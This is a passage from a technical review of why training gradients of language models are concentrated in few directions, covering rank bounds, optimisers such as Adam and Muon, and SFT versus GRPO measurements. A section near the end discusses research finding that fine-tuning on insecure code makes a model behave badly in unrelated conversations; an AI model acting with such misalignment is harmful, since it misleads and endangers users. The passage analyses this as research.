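The rank of a stack also cannot exceed the number of gradients in it, $N$, and random gradients come close to that maximum. For a stack the size of Rosser's, with 5,000 gradients of 2.2 million entries each, the noise formula gives a stable rank of about 4,550, or 91% of the maximum. A stable rank of 50 would be strong evidence of shared directions in a stack that size, but no evidence of them in a stack of 50 gradients, where 50 is the maximum.

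## Theory: why gradients are concentrated whatever the task

The gradient of a single weight matrix has a rank limit much like that of a stack, because it is also a sum of simple pieces, one from each token. This structure makes gradients concentrated even when the training data contain nothing in particular to learn. The optimiser then changes the concentration when it turns the gradient into an update.

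### One piece per token

At token $t$, a layer turns its input $x_t$, also called its activation, into $y_t = Wx_t$. Let $\delta_t$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to $y_t$, which is the output error at that token. Raising the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ by a small amount raises entry $i$ of $y_t$ by that amount times entry $j$ of $x_t$, and the loss changes in proportion to entry $i$ of $\delta_t$. Adding this up over all tokens gives the whole gradient matrix:

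$$G=\sum_t \delta_t x_t^\top .$$

Every term has rank one, with the error as its output pattern and the activation as its input pattern, so $N$ tokens give a gradient of rank at most $N$. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) proves this bound for language models and notes that the rank is lower when the activations or the errors are linearly dependent. *MSign* (Ren, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an attention layer's hidden states and errors both have rank at most $r$, so do the gradients of its query, key, value and output matrices.

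Only tokens with a non-zero error count towards the bound on the gradient's rank. SFT usually puts the loss on the answer alone, so near the top of the network the bound is the length of the answer. Katz and colleagues put the loss on a single final token, and the gradients of the last layer's feed-forward matrices then have rank one. In lower layers the bound is the length of the whole prompt, because the final token attends to earlier ones and backpropagation returns errors to them. For a 200-token question with a 10-token answer, the bound is 10 at the top and about 210 further down. Both are low for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, and both follow from the number of tokens.

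A batch of 16 examples with 500 tokens each has 8,000 pieces, enough for that matrix's gradient to have full rank. But extra tokens may add mostly weak directions. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) examined the errors at the output of Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. It found that fewer than 1,000 directions reproduced 70% of the error matrix, whereas reproducing 99.9% took more directions as the batch grew, up to 30,000 for a batch of 500,000 tokens.

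### A shared direction is enough

Suppose four tokens have activations (3,1,0,0,0), (3,0,1,0,0), (3,0,0,1,0) and (3,0,0,0,1). Let their errors be four unit vectors at right angles, so that the tokens have nothing in common in how the output should change. The gradient is

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}3&1&0&0&0\\3&0&1&0&0\\3&0&0&1&0\\3&0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix's squared singular values are 37, 1, 1 and 1, so its rank is 4 but its stable rank is only 40/37, or about 1.08. Without the column of threes, all four singular values would be 1 and the stable rank would be 4, so the strong direction comes entirely from what the inputs share.

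The same thing happens with random errors. Multiplying out the sum gives

$$G^\top G=\sum_{s,t}(\delta_s\cdot\delta_t)\,x_s x_t^\top .$$

If the errors are independent with mean zero and equal variance, the terms with $s\neq t$ average to zero, leaving a multiple of $\sum_t x_t x_t^\top$. The gradient's energy then has the same distribution over input directions as the activations' energy.

For a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix with 1,000 tokens and random errors, the stable rank of the gradient is about 2 if half of each activation's energy lies along one shared direction and the rest is random. If the activations are fully random, it is about 148, because, by random matrix theory, the largest singular value of a product of two random matrices of this size is about $\sqrt{6.75}$ when each has a mean squared singular value of 1. The Gaussian baseline for a matrix of this shape is 250. A gradient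 can therefore fall well below the baseline even when the activations and errors have no structure, and much further below it when the activations share a direction.

A better baseline keeps the real activations and errors and breaks only the link between them, by pairing each error with another token's activation. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning*, tested this on the gradients of the query and key matrices in copies of Pythia-410M trained on ordinary text, with SFT and with DPO. With the real pairs, the 50 input directions, out of 1,024, along which the activations vary most held 49% of the gradient's energy for ordinary text and 37% for both SFT and DPO. These shares are 10.0 and 7.6 times what 50 randomly chosen directions would hold. With the mismatched pairs, the ratios were 9.8 for ordinary text and 7.9 for both SFT and DPO.

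Shuffling destroys any relation between a token's input and the change required in its output, yet the concentration stayed almost the same. The test covers three layers of one small model and measures only the energy in those 50 directions, so the gradient may still carry information about the task in other ways. For matrices that write to the hidden state, the errors matter more than the activations, and the errors are concentrated too. In OLMo 2 1B, 50 of 2,048 directions held 55–59% of the variance of the errors under SFT.

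### Why activations share a direction

Some of the sharing comes from the architecture. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so its outputs have a positive average. Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2025), in *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?*, turn this into a bound. If $z$ is a random activation vector, the stable rank of a large collection of such vectors is at most about

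$$\frac{\mathbb E\|z\|_2^2}{\|\mathbb E z\|_2^2}.$$

For a standard Gaussian input, the average ReLU output is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ and the average squared output is 1/2. Dividing the second by the square of the first gives $\pi$, so the stable rank is at most about 3.14 however wide the layer is. The theorem holds for Gaussian inputs with any fixed weights, or for any fixed inputs with Gaussian weights in that layer, given enough examples or neurons.

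The result also extends to transformers with random initial weights. The activations after each ReLU have a stable rank of at most $2\pi$. The bound for most other hidden states grows with the square of the depth but does not depend on the width or the sequence length. At the input, the bound is roughly one divided by the frequency of the most common token, which made up about one in 26 tokens in the training text for a small language model, a version of NanoGPT. A common token can thus give the activations a strong direction. The theorem covers only initialisation, but the stable rank of the model's feed-forward activations stayed far below its maximum of 3,072 throughout training.

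Not every activation function has this effect. SwiGLU, used in the Llama and Qwen models, multiplies two signals together, and its average output is close to zero at initialisation. In Davis and Drusvyatskiy's experiment with random SwiGLU features, the stable rank grew in proportion to the width. This growth affects the matrix that follows the SwiGLU, so two matrices in the same model may have different baselines.

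### When one or two directions dominate

Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar (2025), in *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them*, derive low rank from the way neurons share an output. Their network has one hidden layer and computes $f(x)=\gamma\sum_j a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x)$, where each $a_j$ is 1 or −1. With $n$ training examples, the gradient for the weights of neuron $j$ is

$$\frac{\gamma a_j}{n}\sum_i r_i\,\sigma'(w_j\cdot x_i)\,x_i,$$

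where $r_i$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output on example $i$. If we replace $\sigma'$ by its average for that neuron, every neuron's gradient becomes a multiple of the same vector, $\sum_i r_i x_i$. The gradient matrix then has rank one.

The variation in $\sigma'$ adds a second direction to the gradient if the data themselves vary strongly along one direction. The theorems assume Gaussian data with an extra standard deviation of $n^\nu$ along one direction $q$. The gradient is approximately rank one for $\nu$ below 1/4, can be approximately rank two between 1/4 and 1/2, and can be approximately rank one again from 1/2 upwards, this time aligned with $q$. In the experiments with 750 examples, $\nu=1/8$ corresponds to an extra standard deviation of about 2.3 and $\nu=3/8$ to about 12.

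These results require the numbers of examples, inputs and neurons to grow in proportion, with fewer examples than inputs. A small group of examples must not dominate the $r_i$, and the size of the weights and the spread of the data must meet further conditions. Below $\nu=1/2$, the activation function must also be smooth and the weights independent of the data, which fits a newly initialized network better than a pretrained one. The results also assume a single output, which is a bigger restriction because a language model has an output for every token in its vocabulary.

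Still, in these theorems the rank of a gradient does not determine its direction. The vector $\sum_i r_i x_i$ depends on the labels, whereas $q$ depends only on the inputs. A rank-one gradient may therefore mostly reflect either the labels or the inputs, and we can't tell which from its rank. Using ReLU instead of a smooth activation function weakens the label-dependent part relative to the input-only part.

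### How activations can be concentrated and gradients spread out

Davis and Drusvyatskiy also find gradients that use many directions, which seems to contradict all this. They measure the gradient's nuclear rank,

$$\frac{(\sum_i\sigma_i)^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2},$$

which is the order-1/2 member of the Rényi family and gives much more weight to weak directions than stable rank does. In the NanoGPT run, the nuclear rank of the gradient at the output layer averaged about 43 over the last 1,000 steps, which leaves open whether a few directions held most of the energy.

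Training can also remove the concentration, however it is measured, as they prove for a simple regression problem. Suppose a single layer $W$ is trained to reproduce the outputs of a target matrix $W_\sharp$ under squared loss. If $B$ is the average of $x x^\top$ over the data, the gradient is $(W-W_\sharp)B$. Let $B$ have one eigenvalue of 1,000 and 999 eigenvalues of 1, let $W_\sharp$ be the identity, and start from $W=0$. The first gradient is $-B$, with a stable rank of 1.001. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1/1,001 shrinks the error along the eigenvector with eigenvalue 1,000 by a factor of 1,001. Every singular value of the new gradient then equals 1,000/1,001, so its stable rank is 1,000.

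The activations are exactly as concentrated as before, but the gradient has spread out because the errors are no longer independent of the activations, and the errors' contributions along the strong direction nearly cancel. The learning rate in this example is unusually convenient. With more ordinary learning rates and several strong directions, the theorem applies only after a short initial period, and the nuclear rank then stays proportional to the dimension for many steps. The theorem assumes fixed activations and exact gradients over the full data set.

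In Ruscio and Thompson's experiment, by contrast, gradients still followed the activations in a model that had finished pretraining. One likely reason is that language models can't predict most tokens exactly, so each batch produces new errors that behave more like independent noise than the errors in the regression problem do.

Jaiswal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Low Rank Gradient Subspace Stabilization to Low-Rank Weights*, make a stronger claim about late training. According to their theorem, the gradient in the limit lies entirely within the directions where the loss curves most. The theorem assumes plain gradient descent, smoothly changing curvature, a lasting gap between the large and small curvatures, a well-behaved loss near its minimum and a restricted class of architectures. The proof sketch shows that the gradient outside the high-curvature directions shrinks. On a quadratic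 loss with a small learning rate $\eta$, however, each step multiplies the gradient along a direction of curvature $\lambda$ by $1-\eta\lambda$, so the gradient along the high-curvature directions shrinks faster, as it did in the regression example. The conclusion seems to need another condition, such as batch noise or a learning rate close to the limit of stability.

Their measurements don't depend on the theorem. They pretrained a 130-million-parameter Llama model with Adam for 25,000 steps and compared the gradient's main directions at different checkpoints. These directions settled quickly in the query and key matrices, but slowly or not at all in the value matrices and two of the three feed-forward matrices. They settled more readily in early and late layers than in middle ones.

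### What Adam and Muon do to the statistics

At Adam's first step, the running averages contain only one gradient. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) gives the exact result for each entry:

$$\frac{G_{ij}}{|G_{ij}|+\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This is close to +1 or −1 unless the gradient entry is itself tiny, so the normalised ℓ1/ℓ2 ratio of the step is close to 1 whatever the ratio of the gradient. If only a fraction $f$ of the entries are non-zero, it is $\sqrt f$. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses this sign pattern as the reference direction for a fine-tuning run, and notes that its length depends only on how many entries are non-zero.

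Later steps are less uniform, but signs still matter most. Balles and colleagues replaced Adam's individual step sizes with their average, and training went about as well. The evenness of an Adam step depends mostly on how consistent the gradients' signs are. If a weight's gradients keep changing sign, their running average is small compared with their typical size, so the weight moves little. For pure noise, the entries of Adam's step are roughly Gaussian with equal variance, which gives a ratio of about 0.80 even when the noise is much stronger in some weights than in others.

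Adam also weakens strong directions but does not remove them. Replacing each entry of the four-token gradient with its sign turns the threes into ones. The squared singular values become 5, 1, 1 and 1, and the stable rank rises from 1.08 to 1.6. With a single token, the step would still have rank one, apart from the effect of $\varepsilon$, because the sign of a product is the product of the signs.

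Ruscio and Thompson measured the same weakening in Pythia-410M. For text, SFT and DPO, the 50 leading activation directions held 10.0, 7.6 and 7.6 times the share of the gradient's energy expected by chance, but only 5.9, 3.1 and 3.1 times that share of the Adam step's energy. The figures for the accumulated update were similar, at 6.7, 3.0 and 3.1. Summing the gradients without Adam's rescaling would have kept nearly all the concentration, at 10.8, 7.4 and 7.6. Because these measurements come from the same runs, they are good evidence that the optimiser causes the reduction. In six released models, the leading directions' share of the update's energy was 12 to 29 times smaller than their share of activation variance. The paper attributes this to the same effect over longer training, but this is an inference because gradients from those runs were not available.

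The optimiser matters even more at the start of training if we measure rank, which counts directions without weighting them. Gurung and Campbell (2026), in *Bi-Phase Training*, trained a three-layer network on CIFAR-10. Each image adds at most one direction to the gradient, so the batch size limits the gradient's rank. After one step of SGD, the rank of the weight change followed this limit, while Adam's first step had a high rank at every batch size. The difference soon disappeared, and with batches of 16, SGD also reached full rank within a few steps.

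Muon, a newer optimiser, acts on singular values instead of entries. It keeps a running average of gradients, $M=U\Sigma V^\top$, and, as *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) sets out, uses $UV^\top$ as the step. This makes all non-zero singular values equal, so the stable rank of the step is the rank of $M$, which would be 4 for the four-token gradient. Practical versions compute the step with a fast approximation, so their singular values are only approximately equal. A high stable rank in a Muon step therefore comes from the algorithm, as does the even spread over entries in Adam's first step.

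The optimiser also changes later gradients by taking the model to different weights. *Muown* (2026) describes a variant of Muon that controls the size of each row of a weight matrix. Batch gradients had a higher effective rank under this variant than under standard Muon, for all six types of weight matrix and throughout training. The effect of an optimiser can depend on the data and architecture. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) reports that stable rank collapsed under AdamW, a version of Adam with separate weight decay, in a small language model but not in an image model with a matched training budget.

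### From single steps to the update

Adding up steps strengthens whatever they have in common. Suppose each step has 1% of its energy in one fixed direction and 99% in fresh noise. Over 100 steps, the fixed part grows 100-fold in length and 10,000-fold in energy, while the noise grows only 100-fold in energy. The fixed direction then holds about half the update's energy, and the stable rank is about 2. The noise raises the ordinary rank because it differs from step to step. This would produce the pattern in Altaf's measurements, with a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones.

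In the regression example, the strong direction does not persist. After $s$ steps, the update has one singular value very close to 1 and 999 others equal to $1-(1000/1001)^s$.

| Steps | Stable rank of the update |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 400 |
| No limit | 1,000 |

The data and the target are the same in every row. Early in training the update reflects the activations, and it matches the target, whose singular values are all equal, only at convergence. After the first step, the gradient's stable rank is already 1,000, while the update's is still 1.0. A short fine-tuning run may therefore have a concentrated update because it stopped early, even if the full solution would use every direction.

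### What has to match in a comparison

A longer response raises the limit on the gradient's rank. It also averages out differences between individual tokens, which can raise the cosine between gradients. The cosine between two tokens' pieces is the cosine between their errors times the cosine between their activations. If this product averages 0.005, both within and between answers, and all pieces have equal norm, the averaging formula for batches gives a gradient cosine of about 0.09 for two 20-token answers and about 0.72 for two 500-token answers. The longer answers appear to agree far more, although the agreement between individual tokens is the same. Studies that compare data of different quality have to rule out this effect of length, because better answers are often longer.

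Batch size has the same two effects. For language models, it is best to match the number of tokens as well as examples, since 64 long answers contain many more tokens than 64 short ones.

The activation spectrum depends on the model, the layer and the text, so even two data sets of equal length can have different baselines. Shuffling the pairs of errors and activations gives a separate baseline for each data set, but not for the update. Comparing updates also requires the same optimiser and settings. The number of training steps should match too, or the comparison should at least cover several checkpoints, because one method may be further along in training than the other.

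## Gradients measured on different data and training objectives

Li and colleagues compared SFT gradients for good and bad training data in nine open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, the largest with 14 billion parameters. They did not match the two sets of answers for length or loss.

### High-scoring and low-scoring data

Li and colleagues ranked the examples in three collections of instructions and answers (WizardLM, OpenHermes 2.5 and Magpie) by four automatic scores. IFD measures how little the instruction helps a model predict the answer. InsTag counts the tags a language model assigns to the instruction. The third score is GPT-4o's rating of the instruction's difficulty, and the fourth comes from a reward model trained to predict which answers people find helpful. For each collection and score, the researchers took the 200 highest-scoring and 200 lowest-scoring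 examples.

The comparison on reasoning data used two sets of mathematics problems, both with step-by-step answers from the model DeepSeek-R1. The high-quality set was s1.1, about 1,000 difficult problems that other researchers had used to train a strong reasoning model. The low-quality set was GSM8K, which consists of grade-school word problems.

They computed the entropy effective rank and the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values, for the gradients of the attention matrices. These are the averages for the output matrices of Qwen2.5-7B:

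| Data and score | Effective rank, high | Effective rank, low | Nuclear norm, high | Nuclear norm, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM, IFD | 165.2 | 12.5 | 2.7 | 8.3 |
| WizardLM, InsTag | 180.5 | 22.3 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| WizardLM, difficulty | 167.8 | 20.7 | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| WizardLM, reward | 166.8 | 41.4 | 2.3 | 6.5 |
| Magpie, difficulty | 195.1 | 151.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Reasoning | 509.9 | 263.1 | 2.5 | 2.8 |

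The high-scoring data had the higher effective rank in every row, and the query, key and value matrices gave the same result. The nuclear norm was less reliable. It hardly differed between the two groups in Magpie, whose creators had already filtered it for quality. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the Magpie examples with high IFD even had the larger nuclear norm, 3.3 versus 2.5, though their effective rank was also higher.

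Li and colleagues also found that the gap in rank between s1.1 and GSM8K grows with model size, and they infer that larger models are more sensitive to the quality of reasoning. For the output matrices, the gap was 118 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 247 in the 7-billion-parameter model. But the matrices also grew, from 1,536 rows and columns to 3,584, so the gap as a share of the maximum rank was about 8% in the smaller model and 7% in the larger.

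### Length and surprise

High-quality answers may produce gradients with higher effective rank simply because they have more tokens, rather than because they teach the model more things at once, as the phrase "richer updates" implies. The loss in these experiments is an average over the answer's tokens, but averaging doesn't remove the effect of length. Dividing by the number of tokens rescales the whole gradient, and effective rank doesn't depend on scale. Suppose each answer token adds one piece to the gradient, and the pieces are equal in size and orthogonal. The gradient then has an effective rank of 13 for a 13-token answer and 165 for a 165-token answer, regardless of content. The gap in the first row of the table is about that large.

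Effective rank also depends on how the model's errors are distributed across tokens. Suppose 100 tokens contribute orthogonal pieces to the gradient. If the pieces are equal in size, the effective rank is 100. If ten of them are 50 times as large as the other 90, because the model assigned those ten tokens a low probability, the effective rank is 21. Concentrating the loss in a few tokens therefore lowers the effective rank, but a high loss alone doesn't, because multiplying all the errors by the same number leaves the rank unchanged.

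The nuclear norm behaves differently. A single token's piece has only one singular value, $\|\delta_t\|\,\|x_t\|$, and the nuclear norm of a sum cannot exceed the sum of the nuclear norms. For an answer of $l$ tokens,

$$\|G\|_*\le\frac1l\sum_t\|\delta_t\|\,\|x_t\|,$$

where $\delta_t$ is the error before the division by $l$. Large norms in the low-scoring groups therefore suggest larger errors per answer token. Long answers made mostly of predictable tokens would produce both of the signs that Li and colleagues associate with quality, a high effective rank and a low nuclear norm.

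Harder problems tend to get longer answers. In *MI-Distillation*, Lan, Hu and colleagues (2026) sorted competition mathematics problems into five levels of difficulty and found that the reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote an average of 1,661 tokens on the easiest level and 5,228 on the hardest. An instruction that GPT-4o rates as difficult probably needs a longer answer too, and s1.1 contains much harder problems than GSM8K.

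Lan and colleagues got the opposite result when they compared different solutions to the same questions. They generated two solutions to each of 500 mathematics problems, a short one from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and a long one from QwQ-32B, and computed the same two statistics on the gradients of smaller Qwen2.5 models that were to be trained on them. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the average effective rank of the value matrices' gradients was 11.1 for the short solutions and 6.4 for the long ones, while the nuclear norm was 2.1 for the short solutions and 3.4 for the long ones. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the rank for the output matrices was 14.9 for the short solutions and 8.8 for the long ones. In the smallest model, the long solutions gave slightly higher ranks in two of the four kinds of matrix and lower ranks in the other two.

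So longer text doesn't always mean a higher rank. The long solutions also differ in style from the short ones, and their larger norms suggest that the student models predicted them less accurately. A few badly predicted tokens in a long, otherwise predictable text would lower the rank, as in the example of the 100 pieces. Lan and colleagues don't report errors for individual tokens, so this explanation is a guess.

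The two papers also give opposite interpretations of the same statistics. Li and colleagues take a small norm to show that the data suit the model and a high rank to show richness, whereas Lan and colleagues treat a large norm as a stronger learning signal and say that a low rank makes the update more "structurally coherent". Almost any result could therefore be interpreted as favorable to the data.

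Performance after training is a better guide. On the same 500 problems, the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models did better after training on short solutions, while the 7-billion one did slightly better after training on long ones. The data with the higher effective rank therefore produced the better model at 3 billion parameters but the worse one at 7 billion. Li and colleagues did not test whether choosing data by these statistics improves training, which they name as the main limitation of their work.

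In the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, the effective ranks are between about 60 and 510 in one paper and mostly between 5 and 15 in the other, even though both papers use the same formula for effective rank, the same averaged loss and long mathematical reasoning as data. The choice of problems seems unlikely to explain such a large difference. Some detail of the computation or the models probably does, and until someone identifies it, only comparisons within each paper are safe.

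### Supervised learning and reinforcement learning

Changing the training objective alters the gradient more than changing the data does. In *Not How Many, But Which*, Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) measured gradients under SFT and GRPO for the same models and the same two sets of math problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH. They measured them at the start of LoRA training, when the matrix $A$ is random and frozen and the matrix $B$ is still zero. At that point, the gradient for $B$ is $GA^\top$ up to a constant, where $G$ is the full gradient, so it keeps a random sample of $G$'s input directions.

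They report an effective rank, the cosine between gradients from different steps, and an "accumulation efficiency", which measures how much of the gradient remains when the steps are added together.

| Model and problems | SFT rank | SFT cosine | SFT efficiency | GRPO rank | GRPO cosine | GRPO efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 2.3 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 24.4 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
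| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 2.6 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 21.8 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 4.0 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 6.6 | −0.04 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | 5.8 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 7.7 | −0.03 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 2.7 | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 2.0 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 8.8 | −0.03 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 12.6 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 5.9 | 0.27 | 0.52 |

In all six comparisons on base models, SFT gradients have lower rank than GRPO gradients and are much more consistent from step to step. Sehanobish and Lovering conclude that SFT gives a concentrated, stable signal, while GRPO gives a diffuse, noisy one. They use this to explain why the choice of which entries of $B$ to train in LoRA matters more under GRPO.

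The accumulation efficiencies add little to the cosines. If $N$ gradients have equal length and an average cosine of $c$, the length of their sum divided by the sum of their lengths is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(N-1)c}{N}},$$

which approaches $\sqrt c$ as $N$ grows. All seven SFT efficiencies are within 0.03 of the square root of the cosine beside them. When the cosine is near zero, the same formula gives $1/\sqrt N$, so the efficiency depends on how many steps one adds. The GRPO values from 0.18 to 0.34 are what between 9 and 31 unrelated gradients would give.

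The size of the contrast also varies a good deal. On GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter base model had a GRPO cosine of 0.41 and a GRPO rank of 2.7, which is lower than the 3-billion model's SFT rank on the same problems. Its GRPO gradients therefore fit the description "high-rank and near-orthogonal" poorly, unlike those of the 1.5-billion model.

### What GRPO subtracts

Part of the contrast follows from the GRPO formula. Write the gradient of an answer's log-probability as $m+e_i$, where $m$ is common to all the answers and $e_i$ is peculiar to answer $i$. The common part might include the layout of a solution and the strong direction that activations share. SFT gives every answer the same weight, so $m$ survives in every step and makes the steps similar. The advantages in a GRPO group add up to zero, and therefore

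$$\sum_i A_i(m+e_i)=\sum_i A_i e_i .$$

The common part cancels, as it does in the difference between the two answers in DPO. The cancellation is incomplete because answers differ in length and share $m$ only roughly. It would still make GRPO gradients less alike, even if rewards were perfectly accurate and the model sampled a thousand answers to each question. A useful control would be to subtract the average gradient from the SFT gradients and measure their cosines again.

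The results for the instruction-tuned model fit this account. On the same grade-school problems from GSM8K, the SFT cosine is 0.96 for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and 0.54 for the instruction-tuned version, while the effective rank rises from 1.5 to 12.6. Instruction tuning has already trained the model to lay out an answer, so it has less to learn from the layout that the training answers share. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from other differences between the two versions, but the 0.96 cosine seems to reflect a shared format more than arithmetic.

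In this model the order of the effective ranks reverses, with SFT at 12.6 and GRPO at 5.9, but SFT still has the higher cosine. SFT can be higher on both measures because GRPO pushes towards some answers and away from others. Two GRPO steps may therefore point in opposite directions along the same line, which lowers the average cosine without adding a direction. For SFT, if the rank and the cosine describe the same set of gradients, a cosine of 0.54 limits the stable rank to about 1.9. The effective rank of 12.6 would then have to come from many weak directions, which the entropy measure weights heavily.

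### Few answers and coarse rewards

GRPO gradients may also be noisy because each one is based on little information. In the training runs on base models, Sehanobish and Lovering sampled four answers to each question and gave each answer a reward of one or zero. A group of four right or four wrong answers provides no learning signal. If a model has the same chance $p$ of solving every question, the probability of such a group is $p^4+(1-p)^4$. Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 9.5% of the GSM8K test problems before training, so under this assumption 67% of its groups would provide no signal.

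Useless groups can't be the whole explanation. The 3-billion-parameter model solved 62.1% of the questions, so by the same formula only about 17% of its groups would be useless, but its cosine was −0.04. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 79.3%, so 40% of its groups would be useless, yet it had the highest GRPO cosine of all. These estimates are rough because questions differ in difficulty, but if useless groups alone explained the cosines, the 7-billion model should clearly have had a lower one than the 3-billion model.

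The groups that do contribute to the gradient still carry sampling noise, which averaging would reduce. By the formula for batches, a cosine of 0.08 between single steps rises to 0.87 between averages of 77 steps, and 0.87 is the SFT value for the same model and problems. The GRPO gradients of Qwen2.5-1.5B could therefore share a direction as consistent as that of SFT, hidden by the noise of small samples. The formula gives no such increase for the three slightly negative cosines, though a cosine with a small positive average could look negative over a short series of steps. Repeating the measurement with 16 or 64 answers per question instead of four would show how much of the difference from SFT is due to reinforcement learning and how much to the small number of answers.

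The paper tests the noise explanation on a small simulated network under two conditions. The condition meant to resemble SFT used clean gradients, batches of 128 and the Adam optimiser. The one meant to resemble reinforcement learning used gradients with added noise, batches of 4, plain SGD and a different kind of target, in which only 5% of the entries to be learned were large. Because all of these changed together, the simulation shows that this combination can make learning depend on which weights are trained, but not that noise is the cause.

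Sehanobish and Lovering also caution that they studied reinforcement learning only on mathematics, and that other rewards or algorithms may give gradients between the two extremes. One reason to expect this is that a graded reward would make ties within a group rarer.

### Agreement between examples

The cosine between the gradients of single examples has a longer history in research on why networks generalise. Gradient coherence is the degree to which the gradients of different examples point the same way. Stiffness, a closely related measure, is how much a gradient step on one example changes the loss on another. Gradient directions that many examples share add up over a batch, while those specific to one example tend to cancel, so a network with coherent gradients should mostly learn patterns that also hold for new data.

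Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2025), in *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks*, note that computing coherence by comparing every pair of examples requires a lot of memory, and that the average reveals little about any one example. They instead compute the cosine between each example's negative gradient and the weights, using only the last layer of an image classifier. On ImageNet, this added about 2.5 seconds to each pass through the data. Unlike coherence, this cosine does not measure how well the examples' gradients agree with each other. Two gradients that each have a cosine of 0.5 with the weights may have a cosine of −0.5 with each other.

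The other way to save memory is to use fewer examples, but this makes the average cosine less certain than the same number of independent pairs would give. A sample of 400 examples contains 79,800 pairs, but each example appears in 399 of them, so one unusual example affects hundreds of cosines. The uncertainty estimate should therefore come from resampling whole examples.

Li and colleagues also report cosines, all within a few thousandths of zero, and conclude that gradient similarity does not indicate data quality. Their cosines compare gradients of different weight matrices, such as the key and value matrices of one layer or the key matrices of neighbouring layers. The rows of two such matrices correspond to different quantities in the network, so there is little reason to expect their gradients to be similar on any data. In Qwen2.5-7B the key and value matrices have about 1.8 million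 entries each, so the cosine between random gradients would typically have a magnitude of 0.0007. The value for Magpie was −0.0007. Cosines between the gradients of different examples for the same matrix could still depend on data quality.

Sehanobish and Lovering compared examples within the same matrices by the signs of their gradients. For each entry of $B$, they measured the fraction of 100 examples that had the more common sign. This fraction averaged between 0.82 and 0.85 for the matrices that write the output of the feed-forward layers, and between 0.76 and 0.80 for the query matrices. Independent random signs would give about 0.54, since they rarely split exactly 50 to 50. The examples agree far more than expected by chance, but they are all mathematics problems with similar answers, and a shared format would also produce agreement.

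### Insecure code and educational code

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) uses gradient cosines to test whether a model responds to the intention behind its training data. It builds on the discovery that training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. The effect does not appear when the prompts say that the insecure code is for teaching or for testing security tools. The two data sets are unusually well matched because they have identical answers and differ only in their prompts.

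Giordani took 400 examples from each set and computed their gradients for the last layer's attention output matrix (about 26 million entries) in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. A heat map shows the cosines between all 800 gradients after mean-centring. Gradients from the same set were often similar, while gradients from different sets often had cosines that were near zero or negative. Giordani interprets this as "opposing" learning signals.

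Mean-centring produces much of the opposition. Let $\bar g_A$ and $\bar g_B$ be the average gradients of the two sets. As the sets are equal in size, the overall average is halfway between them, and subtracting it leaves the two sets with averages of

$$\tfrac12(\bar g_A-\bar g_B)\quad\text{and}\quad-\tfrac12(\bar g_A-\bar g_B).$$

These are exact opposites, no matter how similar the original gradients were. Suppose every insecure example has the gradient (10, 1) and every educational one has (10, −1). Their cosine is 0.98, so a small gradient step on either set would lower the loss on both. After centring, the gradients are (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the cosine is −1. The paper's description could also mean that the columns of the table of cosines were centred instead of the gradients, but that would also force the average cosines within and between sets to have opposite signs.

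The blocks in the heat map show that the prompts make a systematic difference to the gradients. If the two sets had the same distribution of gradients, the cosines after centring would be close to zero on average everywhere, and no blocks would be visible. Showing that the sets move the model's weights in opposite directions would require negative cosines before centring, which seems unlikely when the answers are the same word for word.

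The nature of the systematic difference is also unclear. Giordani argues that the prompts are comparable in length and format and that the gradients reflect the user's intent. In the printed examples, though, the educational prompts are two to three times as long, and both end with the same notice that the code intentionally contains vulnerabilities. The answer's tokens attend to the prompt, so a repeated notice could shift the activations of every educational example in the same direction. The notice should also make the flaws in the code less surprising to the model, and so reduce the errors at those tokens. This second effect would depend on the prompt's meaning, but it need not involve any judgement about good and bad intentions. Giordani accepts in an appendix that structural differences between the data sets could drive the effect. A simple test would be to add an equally long and repetitive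 notice on a harmless subject.

### Concentration in a few weights

The rank measurements so far describe how gradients are concentrated over directions. Researchers have studied concentration over individual entries since at least 2024, when Song, Li and colleagues published *Sparse is Enough in Fine-tuning Pre-trained Large Language Models*. They plotted the gradients of one layer of RoBERTa-Large, an older language model, on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They found that 1% of the entries accounted for 99% of the gradient's norm, a pattern they called "quasi-sparse". With random weights instead of pretrained ones, the same network had a more even gradient, and its largest entries were about a hundred times smaller.

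These figures put a ceiling on the normalised ℓ1/ℓ2 ratio. If the norm is Euclidean, 1% of the entries hold about 98% of the energy. The ratio is then highest when the entries are equal within each of the two groups, which gives

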